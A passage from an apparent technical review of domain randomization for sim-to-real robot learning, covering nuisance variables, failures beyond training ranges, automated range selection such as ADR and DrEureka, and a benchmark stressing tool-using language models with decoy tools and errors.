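A policy can also disregard an instruction because the scene is enough to identify the task. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tested four policies in simulation with altered instructions and counted how often they still completed the original task. Replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence lowered success for all four. Replacing only a noun usually lowered it less, except on LIBERO-Goal, where the tasks share one scene and only the instruction identifies the goal. The experiment changed nouns, not colours, but the same problem could arise if the red block were the target in nearly every training scene that contained one.

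Robustness tests can also contain the specification error. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, 2026) presents a benchmark that changes the colours and textures of objects but not the instruction. This is a fair test if the instruction is to pick up "the cup". If the instruction is to pick up "the red cup" and the cup is now green, a robot that does nothing has arguably interpreted the instruction better than one that picks it up.

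### A test with two policies

Ilse and colleagues admit that designers usually cannot check whether an image edit affects only nuisance features. In a simulator, though, a designer can test whether a parameter is a nuisance by comparing two policies.

1. Choose one parameter and several widths for its range, and keep everything else the same.
2. At each width, train one policy that receives the parameter's true value as an extra input, and another that receives only what the real robot will sense. Train several networks of each kind.
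3. Test every policy in new worlds from its own training range.
4. Compare how the two errors grow as the range widens.

If both policies get worse, the task itself has become harder or has changed. If only the uninformed policy gets worse, the range varies something the policy needed to know. The puck task shows what to expect, with friction ranges of 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.5 and the best possible policy in each case. (For colour, the ranges are any two of different widths.)

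| Parameter and task | Error if informed, narrow and wide range | Error if uninformed, narrow and wide range | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Nuisance |
| Friction, one push | 0 and 0 | 0.20 m and 0.44 m | The policy lacks information it needs |
| Friction, one push of at most 0.3 | 0.11 m and 0.18 m | 0.20 m and 0.44 m | It lacks information, and the task also gets harder |
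| Friction, with a test push first | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | The policy can identify friction |

In the third row, part of the error arises because the robot is too weak to push the puck far enough on rough tables, even when the policy knows the friction. The rest comes from missing information. The first and last rows have identical errors, although colour is a nuisance and friction is not. To tell the two cases apart, the designer can check whether the informed policy acts differently when the parameter changes.

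A rising error in the informed policy can also mean that the reward no longer matches the randomized scene. Suppose the simulator repaints two blocks at random and the instruction is "pick up the red block", but the policy is always rewarded for picking up block one. A policy that receives both colours as input picks up the red block and gets no reward half the time. The designer can find this fault by doing the task correctly by hand in the simulator and checking whether the reward is given.

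Kumar's walking robot provides one point on such a graph. In simulation, the policy given accurate information about its situation had a success rate about 14 percentage points higher than the policy given none. Without results for other range widths, we can't tell how much harder the ranges made the task itself.

The test needs a third policy when two variables are linked, such as an object's size and mass. If the simulator draws them independently, a policy that knows the mass will do well and one that sees only the size will do badly. The designer might conclude that the robot needs a scale, when linking size and mass in the simulator would have been enough. Training the third policy on the same ranges, but with size and mass linked, would show this.

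Tests run in simulation cannot reveal a relationship that the simulator doesn't model. If gloss and friction are unrelated in every simulated world, gloss will look like a nuisance no matter how many policies the designer trains. The designer can find out whether gloss predicts friction only by measuring real tables.

### Four ways to fix the error

The most direct remedy is to let the robot observe the variable, by adding a sensor or changing the object. An ordinary centre sticker on a Rubik's cube looks the same after a quarter turn, so a single image can't show how far the face has rotated. OpenAI's team therefore cut a corner out of each centre sticker on one of its cubes. The designer can also state the goal differently. For doors and other jointed objects, *MolmoB0T* marks the target with a point in the image, so the robot can find it whatever its colour. Training should include sensor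 errors, because a policy trained on perfect readings will rely on them too much on the real robot. If a friction sensor is off by 10%, a puck that should stop at 1 m will miss the mark by about 10 cm.

Designers can instead update the reward, the instruction or the correct action whenever the variable changes. Raileanu and colleagues point out that flipping a game's image swaps which action, left or right, earns the reward. The designer can safely flip the image by also swapping the two actions and the words "left" and "right" in any instruction. This doesn't work for things with no natural mirror image, such as printed labels or a screw thread. Colour names are also hard to update, because someone has to decide at what hue a red block becomes orange.

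For linked variables, the simulator can draw one first and then draw the other from a range that depends on it:

p(size, mass) = p(size) · p(mass | size).

The second range should be as wide as the real spread. When one of two identical cardboard boxes may be full of books and the other empty, size is a poor guide to mass, and the robot should learn to rely on it less. A correlation that holds in one warehouse may also fail in another, as with the glossy tables. The designer can guard against this by sampling size and mass independently for a small share of the boxes, though the robot will then be somewhat less accurate on ordinary ones.

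The last option is to leave the variable fixed or nearly fixed, as OpenAI did with the hue of its block. This is the easiest to set up and keeps all the information in the colours. However, training with only a 1% variation in hue does little to prepare a policy for a faded sticker or a coloured lamp.

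## What happens when the world falls outside the ranges

The simplest way for a robot to end up outside its training ranges is for a randomized parameter to go past its limit, as when a puck-pushing robot trained on friction from 0.2 to 0.4 has to push across ice. An engineer can detect this by measuring the friction and comparing it with the range in the configuration file.

Combinations of parameters are harder to check. If the simulator calculates a box's mass from its size, the simulated robot never lifts a large, hollow box, even though the box's size and mass may each be within range. Drawing each parameter independently allows every combination, but rarely produces one in which many parameters are extreme at once.

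The simulator may also have no parameter for the condition that causes a failure. A film of oil on the table or a slight tilt has no entry in the file, so comparing the file with the site will not reveal it.

### The 2018 policy, run again in 2019

The clearest case of a policy failing on changed hardware comes from OpenAI's robot hand. During the Rubik's cube project, Akkaya and colleagues reran the 2018 block-turning policy, with the same network, on the modified hand. The last row of the table is for a new policy they trained in the improved simulator with the old, manually set ranges.

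| Policy | Mean successes, simulation | Mean successes, real hand | Median, real hand | Best and worst of ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, as published | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 | 50 and 1 |
| 2018 policy, run again | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 | 17 and 0 |
| New policy, old ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 | 11 and 0 |

In the meantime the team had extended the rubber on the fingertips to improve grip, moved the tracking lights' cables inside the fingers, and fitted a larger wrist pulley and better tendon tensioners. They had also lowered the motors' torque limits to the minimum at which the hand still reliably reached its commanded positions, because this prevented breakages.

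Akkaya and colleagues write that the old policy presumably did worse because both the physical setup and the simulation had changed. The simulator change can explain only the lower score in simulation, because the 2018 policy had finished training before the simulator changed. That leaves changes to the hand and the equipment around it to explain the drop on the real hand.

They blame the new policy's failure on the ranges, which nobody had retuned for the new hardware. The policy's score of 42.5 in simulation did not reveal the problem, because the simulated test drew its worlds from the same hand-set ranges as the training, and the real hand was apparently outside them.

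Ten trials are enough to show that something changed. If the old policy had been as good in 2019 as in 2018, a gap as large as the one between 18.8 and 4.0 would appear only once or twice in a hundred comparisons. Ten trials are too few to separate 4.0 from 2.7, and no number of trials could show which change caused the drop, because the team made all the changes before running the policy again. No one checked whether the rebuilt hand was outside a particular range, either. The new fingertips may well have had a friction coefficient within the old limits. But rubber that covers more of the finger also changes where the block can rest without slipping, which a friction range does not represent.

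The ADR policy trained for just as long did much better on the same rebuilt hand, although the algorithm had no information about the rubber or the torque limits. This is the best evidence that very wide ranges can cover changes nobody planned for, but it comes from only one trained network.

### The glove and the giraffe

Akkaya and colleagues also tested the Rubik's cube policy under stranger conditions, none of which had been part of its training. They put a rubber glove on the hand, strapped several fingers together, covered the hand and the cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. They report that the policy could still perform multiple face rotations and flips under all of these conditions, but they did not quantify the tests.

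The undisturbed policy averaged 26.8 successful moves, so it could have lost most of its ability and still made "multiple" successful moves. Without failure counts, we can't tell whether the glove reduced its performance by a tenth or by nine tenths.

The disturbances were also more like the training conditions than they look. A glove changes friction, which ADR had varied widely. A poke from a giraffe applies a force to the cube, and training had included random forces on every piece of it. Strapped fingers respond badly to commands, and training had also distorted the commands. The tests show that the policy tolerated new causes of familiar effects, which is useful in practice but weaker than tolerating any disturbance.

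The broken-joint experiment is a better test, because the team ran it thousands of times in simulation and their list of randomizations does not include disabled joints. Hands that started a trial with a disabled joint became faster and more reliable over all 50 flips, so the policy was adapting to a fault it had not trained on. They never performed as well as an intact hand, probably partly because a hand with a disabled joint can do less.

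### When one range covers for another

A randomization range can help with a change the simulator doesn't model if that change has the same effect as a value inside the range. Suppose the robot with the puck trained on friction from 0.2 to 0.4 and learned a single push of 0.277, and someone then tilts the table 3° downhill. The simulator has no parameter for tilt, but if the surface has friction 0.3, the puck slows as it would on a level table with friction 0.25. That value is inside the range, so the puck stops at 1.12 m, an error the robot also made in training. At 10°, the equivalent friction is 0.12, far below the range, and the puck slides 2.3 m.

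A robot that makes a test push first does even better on the 3° slope. It infers a friction coefficient of 0.25, which predicts the motion correctly even though it isn't the surface's true coefficient, so a second push in the same direction reaches the target.

The same robot also fails on a film of oil. Oil drags harder on a fast puck than on a slow one, so no single friction coefficient describes it. Suppose the test push of 0.1 sends the puck 0.33 m. The robot estimates the friction at 0.3 and pushes again with 0.2 to move the puck another 0.67 m. If the drag is proportional to speed, the puck moves only 0.47 m and stops 20 cm short. Widening the friction range would not help, because the estimate of 0.3 was already in the middle of it.

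So wide ranges for the randomized parameters help with an effect that wasn't randomized if some setting within those ranges makes the robot move in nearly the same way as the effect would. More varied settings make such a match more likely.

The random networks that OpenAI used to disturb the hand were an attempt to improve that chance directly. Each one receives the positions of the fingertips and the cube and proposes a command, which the simulator mixes with the policy's:

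a = (1 − α)·a(policy) + α·a(random network).

The network also produces a force and a twist for every piece of the cube, scaled by a second number, β. ADR widens the ranges of α and β as it does the other ranges, and the simulator can draw them separately for each joint and each piece. Because the network keeps its weights for a whole episode, the same pose produces much the same disturbance throughout that episode. Unlike ordinary noise, this disturbance does not average out, and in that respect it resembles a sticking tendon or a bent finger.

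Akkaya and colleagues note that a powerful enough network could, in principle, imitate any fault in the hand's motors and tendons. A random network will rarely reproduce a particular fault, so the policy has to cope with many different faults that don't match it. The team compared the networks with alternatives only in simulation, so how much the networks helped on the real hand is unknown.

Walking robots provide the more impressive examples. Kumar and colleagues trained their four-legged robot on terrain that had no sinking ground, obstructive vegetation or stairs. The real robot then crossed sand, mud, tall grass and a pile of dirt without failing. It descended the stairs of a hiking trail in 70% of trials and crossed piles of cement and pebbles in 80%.

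Kumar and colleagues included rough ground in training, along with large variations in friction, load and motor strength. A foot sinking into sand and a leg with a weak motor may need similar corrections, and the robot's eight-number code can represent both in the same way. This would explain the robot's success on sand, though the outdoor trials do not test the explanation. The researchers say that training should cover the situations the robot will meet, which is a more cautious position than their results might suggest.

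### A table 6 mm too high

Softer hardware makes some errors easier to absorb. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation*, describes an arm trained with domain randomization to pick up objects in a simulator where everything was rigid. The real arm ran the policy with either a rigid gripper or a compliant one that gives way on contact. Raising the table by 6 mm had the following effect.

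| Gripper | Achieved a lift | Triggered a safety stop |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Compliant | 63.3% | 16.7% |

A policy that tries to put the fingers 6 mm below the real surface presses them into the table. If a rigid gripper and its arm give way by 1 mm per 20 newtons, the fingers press with 120 newtons, and a safety system may well stop the arm. If a softer gripper gives way by 1 mm per newton, the fingers press with only 6 newtons, and the grasp can continue.

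The percentages are consistent with 30 attempts per gripper, which would mean 19 lifts with the compliant gripper and 11 with the other. With so few attempts, the difference in lifts might still be luck, but the fall in safety stops from 16 to 5 would be hard to explain that way. The simulator did not include the compliant gripper, so the policy had never practised with it. Leaving the ranges can therefore help if the change makes the task more forgiving.

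*Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025) similarly argues that making the whole robot soft reduces the need for randomization. Its robot, Baloo, is a compliant torso that lifts large objects by hugging them. Baloo succeeded in 88% of real attempts, against 94.1% in simulation, with no explicit sim-to-real techniques. Objects slipped in 12% of real attempts, against 3.4% in simulation. The argument is plausible for gripping and lifting, where a soft body spreads the contact, but it would be harder to make for the puck, which needs a precise push.

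### Cloth, rope and touch

A simulator can be wrong in more ways about a soft object than about a rigid one. Six numbers describe a rigid block's position and orientation, but a cloth can fold in countless ways, and its folds can hide most of it from the camera. How it falls also depends on its stiffness and friction, which aren't visible. He and Xu conclude in their survey that deformable objects have the widest reality gap.

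They describe four projects, each of which transferred something different to the robot.

| What the simulator supplied | Result |
|---|---|
| A complete policy, trained with randomized images and physics (Matas and colleagues, 2018) | About 90% success on the easiest cloth task, 40% on diagonal folding, 47% on hanging |
| Demonstrations by a program that knew the cloth's exact state (Seita and colleagues, 2020) | The real cloth covered 83 to 95% of its target area, over 180 trials |
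| A way of matching points between images of the same cloth (Ganapathi and colleagues, 2021) | 80.3% average success over ten tasks on two real robots |
| A single movement that stretches the cloth and flings it out (Ha and Song, 2022) | Over four times the coverage of a slow-moving baseline, after more training on the real robot |

The first project relied most directly on randomization. Its policy handled the easy task well but failed more than half the time on folding and hanging, where the behaviour of the material matters more. He and Xu say that changing what the robot takes from the simulator narrows the gap most, and that randomizing harder narrows it least. They also warn that four experiments with different tasks and measures can't support a ranking. Their claim about randomization is therefore an informed judgement that no one has confirmed by measurement.

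The example of the puck on oil suggests why the judgement may be right. If the simulated cloth folds according to the wrong equations, no stiffness value will make it fold correctly, and a wider range only adds more cloths that are wrong in the same way. Flinging the cloth avoids much of this problem because it spreads the cloth in one motion and does not depend on predicting every fold.

He and Xu expect the same difficulty with touch. Contact forces depend on microscopic surface features that robot models leave out, so randomization alone should transfer touch less reliably than vision. They point out that no controlled study has tested this.

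### Software agents with unreliable tools

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) apply domain randomization to language models that call software tools, for example to search a database. In one test, they deliberately leave whole kinds of disturbance out of training, which is rare in robotics.

They start from 199 tasks and disturb them in 22 ways, each based on a documented bug or an earlier study. Four change the wording of requests or tool descriptions, for example by adding typos. Six add decoy tools, often with the same name as the right one. Six give tools misleading names or misleading statements about cost and speed. The last six make the first tool call return an error, such as a timeout, to test whether the model recovers.

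Across 21 models, changes in wording lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points. Decoys usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points, tool errors by about 30 and misleading descriptions by about 40. Larger models were more accurate on undisturbed tasks, but their accuracy did not reliably fall less when tasks were disturbed.

Zhou and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a small model on about 4,000 disturbed examples, which covered every kind of disturbance except tool errors. They trained a comparison model the same way on undisturbed examples.

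| Test | Before this training | Trained on undisturbed examples | Trained on disturbed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Wording | 59.4% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Decoy tools | 41.3% | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Misleading descriptions | 16.2% | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Tool errors (never in training) | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

With training on disturbed examples, accuracy after tool errors rose from 32.3% to 41.2%, although neither model had trained on such errors. The loss relative to undisturbed tasks shrank by 27%. Cases where the model made no second call fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to a habit of retrying, which is also the right response to a timeout.

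The first column makes this less surprising. Before this training, the model lost 23.7 points to tool errors. Training on undisturbed examples increased the loss to 31.5 points, while training on disturbed ones left it at 23.1. By that measure, randomization mostly prevented the damage from ordinary training and added little to the tolerance the model already had.

In a smaller but cleaner experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained two models on equally large sets. The first set included only wording changes and decoys, while the second also included misleading descriptions. On misleading descriptions, the first model scored 23.0% and the second 30.3%, compared with 18.8% for a model trained on undisturbed examples. Training only on the other disturbances therefore gave a little over a third of the improvement achieved by including misleading descriptions.

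They also tested the model trained without disturbances under two harder conditions. Adding a typo to a misleading description made no difference, but accuracy was already down to 6.9% and could not have fallen much further. When a timeout could recur up to three times instead of happening once, recovery dropped from 47.7% to 14.6%. A policy can therefore handle a disturbance that happens once and still fail when it persists, and a range that specifies only the size of a disturbance does not cover how long it lasts.

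All these errors come from a test program, so the results don't show how the models would do with live tools. The design would still be worth copying in robotics. A team could randomize everything except friction and measure how much tolerance to changes in friction the policy acquires anyway.

### One step past the trained edge

To find out how far a policy's learned tolerance extends, engineers need to move one parameter past the limit of its training range in small steps on a real robot and record where the policy starts to fail. Most existing tests do only part of this.

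*Beyond Domain Randomization* tested a legged robot with 15 kg of added weight and on plastic coated with oil. The policy trained with ordinary ranges failed every trial in both conditions. The team then used about half an hour of real data to correct a learned model of the robot and retrained the policy in that model. After this, the robot succeeded in four of five trials with the weight and in all five on the oil. The original policy's limit must be below 15 kg, but it can't be located from tests at a single weight.

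Kumar and colleagues tested in simulation on slightly wider ranges than they trained on, with loads of up to 7 kg instead of 6 and friction of up to 6.0 instead of 4.5. If the simulator drew values evenly, at least nine in ten test worlds had some value outside the training range. But a single success rate for all the test worlds combines results from just inside the training limits with results from just outside them.

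*CARO (2026)* trained a four-legged robot on flat ground with an added mass of −1 to 3 kg, then tested it in simulation across combinations of heavier loads and rougher terrain. Every method used the same ranges and reward, so the sweep isolates how each policy adapts. The paper also reports four experiments on the real robot. Mehta's team also used simulation to test puck friction below the trained range.

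The delay experiment on the four-legged Laikago comes closest to the full test on hardware. The robot tolerated delays more than 50% beyond the training range, but the experiment covered only one parameter, on one robot, with moderate gaits.

It may also help to train on a range that extends well beyond the expected conditions. In *AffordSim (2026)*, a real arm had to move a banana from somewhere in a 10 cm window onto a plate. The robot model π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts when the training positions covered the same window, and in 5 of 10 when they covered 20 cm. But the wider window also had four times as many demonstrations, and two extra successes in ten could easily be luck.

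A full sweep would also help show how the policy handles the parameter. For example, a puck-pushing robot trained on friction from 0.2 to 0.4 might make a single push of 0.277, or it might first make a test push to estimate the friction. The second version would have learned never to estimate a friction above 0.4, because no training surface was rougher.

| Real friction | Single push stops short by | Test push, then a second push, stops short by |
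|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 cm | 0 cm |
| 0.4 (trained edge) | 31 cm | 0 cm |
| 0.5 | 45 cm | 16 cm |
| 0.6 | 54 cm | 28 cm |

The single push gets steadily worse, with no abrupt change at the edge of the range. The other robot is perfect up to the edge and then begins to miss. If it had learned the general rule, its error would stay at zero throughout. An engineer who tested only inside the range could not tell the general rule from the one that stops at 0.4.

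Each step needs enough attempts to give a useful estimate of the success rate. With 30 attempts and a true success rate of 80%, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so an eight-step sweep takes 240 attempts per policy and still detects only large drops in success. Repeating the sweep with policies trained on narrower and wider ranges would show whether the point of failure moves with the edge of the training range. Engineers could then use the measured point to set how early a monitor for declared operating conditions should warn. Delay is a good parameter to test first, because software can add it a millisecond at a time, whereas testing payload means loading weights onto a robot that might fall.

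## How much of the choice can be automated

Few engineers want to retune and retest a robot every time its randomization ranges are wrong. OpenAI presented automatic domain randomization (ADR) as a way to end manual tuning, and later methods search for ranges statistically or ask a language model to choose them. Sceptics reply that a person still has to tell the algorithm which parameters exist and what counts as success, and that these choices are harder to notice than a range's upper and lower bounds in a configuration file. The two sides disagree about how much these remaining choices affect the robot.

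### Searching for ranges by their results

Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, treat the ranges as one more thing to optimize. An outer loop proposes a distribution of simulator parameters, an inner loop trains a policy on it, and the policy's score on the target robot shows whether the proposal was good. They look for

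max over φ of J(real, π_φ),

where φ holds the mean and variance of every parameter, and π_φ is the policy that does best on average in worlds drawn from that distribution. The outer loop tries a batch of proposals and moves towards the ones that scored best.

Vuong and colleagues used a second simulator in place of a real robot. They trained a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker in one simulator and scored them in the other. Over five repeats, searching for a better randomization distribution improved the hopper's score by 102% on average and the walker's by 80%, compared with the starting distribution. They conclude that optimization can improve on distributions chosen by hand, but their starting distribution had not been tuned. It was centred on the first simulator's defaults and gave every parameter a variance of 1, including masses, damping coefficients and gravity.

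How much variation a variance of 1 allows depends on the unit. For a 4 kg leg, the standard deviation would be 1 kg, a quarter of the leg's mass, if the simulator uses kilograms, but only 1 gram if it uses grams. Vuong and colleagues also drew every parameter independently in their search, for simplicity. This is still common. *Humanoid SRL* (2026), which adds extra limbs to a humanoid, does the same unless it specifies otherwise.

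### Linear or logarithmic

A designer also chooses the scale on which the simulator draws values. Suppose the puck robot trains on friction from 0.1 to 0.5. A uniform draw on a linear scale makes every interval of width 0.1 equally likely. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling is equally likely, so values from 0.1 to 0.2 come up as often as values from 0.2 to 0.4.

| Scale | Share of episodes with friction below 0.2 | Best push | Stops at, if friction is 0.3 |
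|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 25% | 0.201 | 0.67 m |
| Logarithmic | 43% | 0.167 | 0.56 m |

Both rows have the same limits. On the logarithmic scale, the best push for a range from a to b is 2ab/(a + b), which is also the push that minimizes the worst-case error. So changing the scale makes this robot push as gently as training it against the worst case would.

Yamamori and colleagues draw their wheeled robot's joint stiffness, from 0.3 to 3 times nominal, on a logarithmic scale and its joint friction on a linear one. The logarithmic scale is sensible for stiffness because a linear draw would make 74% of the simulated robots stiffer than nominal, compared with 48% on the logarithmic scale. But a reader who saw only "0.3 to 3" could not tell which scale was used in training.

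### Asking a language model

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, use the language model GPT-4 to write both the reward and the ranges.

1. GPT-4 reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, and writes several reward functions. A policy trains on each, and a score that the researchers defined picks the best. GPT-4 then revises the winner, and the cycle repeats.
2. The program runs the winning policy in altered simulators. It changes one parameter at a time, tries values of very different sizes, and records which ones the policy can still handle.
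3. The lowest and highest values that pass become the limits of that parameter's span.
4. GPT-4 receives the spans, decides which parameters to randomize, and picks a range inside each span, with a reason. It does this 16 times.
5. New policies train on each of the 16 sets of ranges, and the researchers try them all on the robot.

ADR would train on the widest ranges the policy can handle. DrEureka instead uses those ranges as outer limits, within which GPT-4 is meant to choose narrower ones. For the four-legged Unitree Go1, the limits were 0 to 10 for friction and 0.5 to 2 for motor strength. Such round numbers probably reflect the values the researchers chose to try, so the policy might have coped with wider ranges.

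The Go1 had to run at 2 m/s along a 5 m track. All rows of the table except the first two use the reward that GPT-4 wrote for DrEureka.

| Reward and ranges | Speed on the real robot | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written reward, human-set ranges | 1.32 m/s | 4.17 m |
| GPT-4's reward without safety instructions, no randomization | 0 | 0 |
| No randomization | 1.21 m/s | 4.17 m |
| Human-set ranges | 1.35 m/s | 4.83 m |
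| The full spans | 1.43 m/s | 4.33 m |
| Ranges picked at random within the spans | 0.98 m/s | 2.81 m |
| GPT-4's ranges, without the spans to guide it | 0.09 m/s | 0.31 m |
| GPT-4's ranges within the spans, average of 16 | 1.66 m/s | 4.64 m |
| GPT-4's ranges within the spans, best of 16 | 1.83 m/s | 5.00 m |

It is fairer to compare human-set ranges with the average of GPT-4's 16 sets than with the best one, because the researchers could identify the best only by running all 16 on the robot. With the same reward, the robot moved faster on average with GPT-4's ranges but went slightly further with the human-set ones. The human-set ranges were at a disadvantage because their designers had made them for a different reward and for a policy that runs at many speeds. The result shows that a language model can match a reasonable set of existing ranges, but not that it can beat an engineer who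 tunes ranges for the task.

The spans seem to matter more than the language model. Without them, 15 of GPT-4's 16 sets of ranges produced jerky and dangerous policies, many of which immediately tripped the motors' safety cut-out. Policies trained on the full spans, with no language model choosing from them, reached 1.43 m/s. GPT-4's choices improved on that and clearly beat random picks.

Ma and colleagues also tried the cross-entropy search that Vuong's team had used, with the same starting variance of 1, but the robot didn't move. The workable span was 10 wide for ground friction but only 0.01 wide for joint friction, so no single variance could suit both. When the search started from the spans, the robot covered the whole track at 1.46 m/s.

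The second and third rows give the clearest evidence that the process still depends on human input. Both policies trained without randomization, but their prompts differed by a few sentences in which the researchers asked for steady, smooth running with the torso near a height of 0.34. The robot failed to walk without those sentences and ran at 1.21 m/s with them. Adding GPT-4's ranges increased its speed by another 0.45 m/s. The wording of the request apparently mattered more than the ranges, although luck may have played a part because each row uses only one reward function.

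DrEureka's other tests also relied on information that people supplied. For a robot hand that rotates a cube, the prompt gave the real cube's measured mass, 46 grams. DrEureka's best policy turned the cube nearly three times as far in 20 seconds as the human-designed one. On average, its policies turned the cube 44% further but held on for only 16 seconds, while the human-designed policy never dropped it. For a test in which the Go1 balanced on a yoga ball, the researchers had already identified the main reality gap and told GPT-4 that the simulated ball was rigid while the real one was soft and bouncy. The robot stayed on the ball for an average of 15 seconds in the lab, with a loose strap in case it fell.

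GPT-4 gives a reason for each range, which human designers seldom do. It kept restitution low because the task did not involve bouncing, and varied gravity slightly to stand in for small slopes. A later engineer can assess these reasons, even if they turn out to be wrong.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*AURA* (2025) has a language model rewrite the randomization file for each stage of training. The model may change the numbers and must add a comment explaining each change. However, the prompt requires it to preserve every parameter name in the original file, so it can't add a missing parameter.

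Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DexSim2Real*, add pictures. A vision-language model compares simulated images with photographs of the real scene and rates their realism from 1 to 10. A search then adjusts the distribution p to maximize

E[realism score] + λ·H(p),

where H is entropy, which rewards variety. On six tasks with a real robot hand, the full system succeeded in 78.2% of trials. With manually tuned ranges instead, it succeeded in 65.8%, and with random numbers in place of the realism scores, in 67.1%. The ratings therefore contributed something that searching alone did not.

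A person still chose λ, and the choice mattered. Success rates ranged from 72.3% to 78.2% across the four values that Zeng and colleagues tried. The highest rate is also their main reported result, so they apparently chose λ using the same trials they used to evaluate the method.

It is also unclear how the method could use a picture to set a range for friction, which the system randomizes from 0.3 to 1.2. Two simulated tables that look the same should get the same rating however slippery they are. Only the entropy term would then affect the friction range, and it always favours a wider one, so something other than the ratings probably set those limits. The method has the opposite weakness with colours, because it pulls them towards realism even when the task doesn't depend on them.

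### What people still choose

The automatic methods leave different choices to the designer.

| Method | The algorithm chooses | A person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| ADR | Both ends of each range | The parameters, their scales, the step size and the number of successes needed to widen a range |
| DORAEMON (Tiboni and colleagues) | The distribution within outer limits | The outer limits, the return that counts as success and the required success rate |
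| Cross-entropy search (Vuong and colleagues) | A mean and variance for each parameter | The parameters, their units, independent draws and the score |
| DrEureka (Ma and colleagues) | The reward, which parameters to vary and their ranges | The list of parameters, the values to try, the success test and the prompts |
| DexSim2Real (Zeng and colleagues) | A distribution that balances realism and variety | The parameters, the photographs, the rating prompt and λ |

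Some of these choices are easier to make than the ones they replace. A designer who doesn't know how much friction varies may well know how many times in a row a hand should turn a block. But a success threshold affects every range at once. If the designer lowers it, the algorithm may widen the ranges for friction, mass and delay, and the designer can't tell from the settings which ones grew or why. He and Xu write that systems like DrEureka "compress expert iteration into prompt iteration", and consider it an open question whether this extends to safety-critical choices.

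### The same ranges on different humanoids

*Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) describes the usual process as repeatedly adjusting the ranges after trials on the real robot. But many teams neither tune their ranges nor automate them. They can instead reuse what worked for somebody else. *No More Marching* (2025), about a walking humanoid, describes its randomization as similar to that of two earlier papers.

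Lin and colleagues trained a box-carrying humanoid and Yamamori and colleagues trained a walking humanoid, both using the same ranges for friction (at least 0.3), restitution and the torso's centre of mass (shifted by up to 5 cm).

*RoboDreamer* (2026) lists the same intervals as Lin's table for static friction, restitution and the torso, and even repeats the ambiguous "push duration" of 1 to 3 seconds.

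The likely source is the public code for *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a system that teaches humanoids to copy human movements. Yamamori and colleagues say they built on this code and replaced only the motor model and the joint controller. *PHUMA* (2025) adopts BeyondMimic's randomization scheme and gives the same static friction. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026), about a dancing humanoid, takes its values from a modified version of the settings file. Lin and colleagues cite BeyondMimic but don't say where their ranges come from.

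Liao and colleagues list ground friction, joint offsets and the torso's centre of mass in their section on randomization, but give neither ranges nor reasons. The ranges appear in *motion tracking*, a web page that documents training code for Unitree robots.

That code includes two details missing from Lin's table. If the team kept these settings, the friction range covers every part of the robot, hands as well as feet, and the simulator draws the values once, at startup.

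Borrowing ranges is a reasonable first step. BeyondMimic's policies performed cartwheels and spinning jumps on a real robot, so its ranges have better evidence behind them than most guesses do. However, Liao and colleagues attribute their success partly to accurate modelling, which let them avoid excessive randomization. Yamamori and colleagues used the same torso range on a robot they built themselves, and they say the reality gap is considerably more severe on such machines than on commercial ones. Even if 5 cm covered the modelling error on the first robot, that is not evidence that it covers the error on the second.

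Without the reasons for each range, an engineer who moves to a new robot can't tell which numbers to change. A friction limit of 0.3 might describe the slipperiest floor in one laboratory, or it might be the lowest value at which training still worked. In the first case, the engineer should measure the new floor. In the second, the engineer should test whether the new robot can learn on a more slippery one. The numbers can also change from one source to another. Joint offsets in *PHUMA* reach 0.025 radians, compared with 0.01 in Lin's table and on the code page.

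### Irrelevant to which goal

Automation has removed much of the tuning, so habit is no longer a good enough reason to set every limit by hand. ADR worked on a rebuilt robot hand where the old manually set ranges failed, and DrEureka produced usable ranges for a running robot in about three hours.

None of the methods reviewed here determines what ought to be irrelevant. CREST repeats a movement while changing one variable at a time, which identifies the variables that affect success, but a person has already defined success. GPT-4 came closer by classing bouncing as largely irrelevant to running, but people had written the list it chose from and set the goal.

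Suppose the success test for the puck robot checks only where the puck stops. The table's varnish is a nuisance variable as long as it doesn't change the friction, and any of these algorithms could safely let the robot ignore it. If the table's owner minds scratches, the varnish becomes a task variable, because the robot should use several gentler pushes on a soft finish. No amount of simulated practice would reveal this, because the test gives the same score whether or not the table is scratched. A language model might generate a question about scratches, but the owner would have to answer it.
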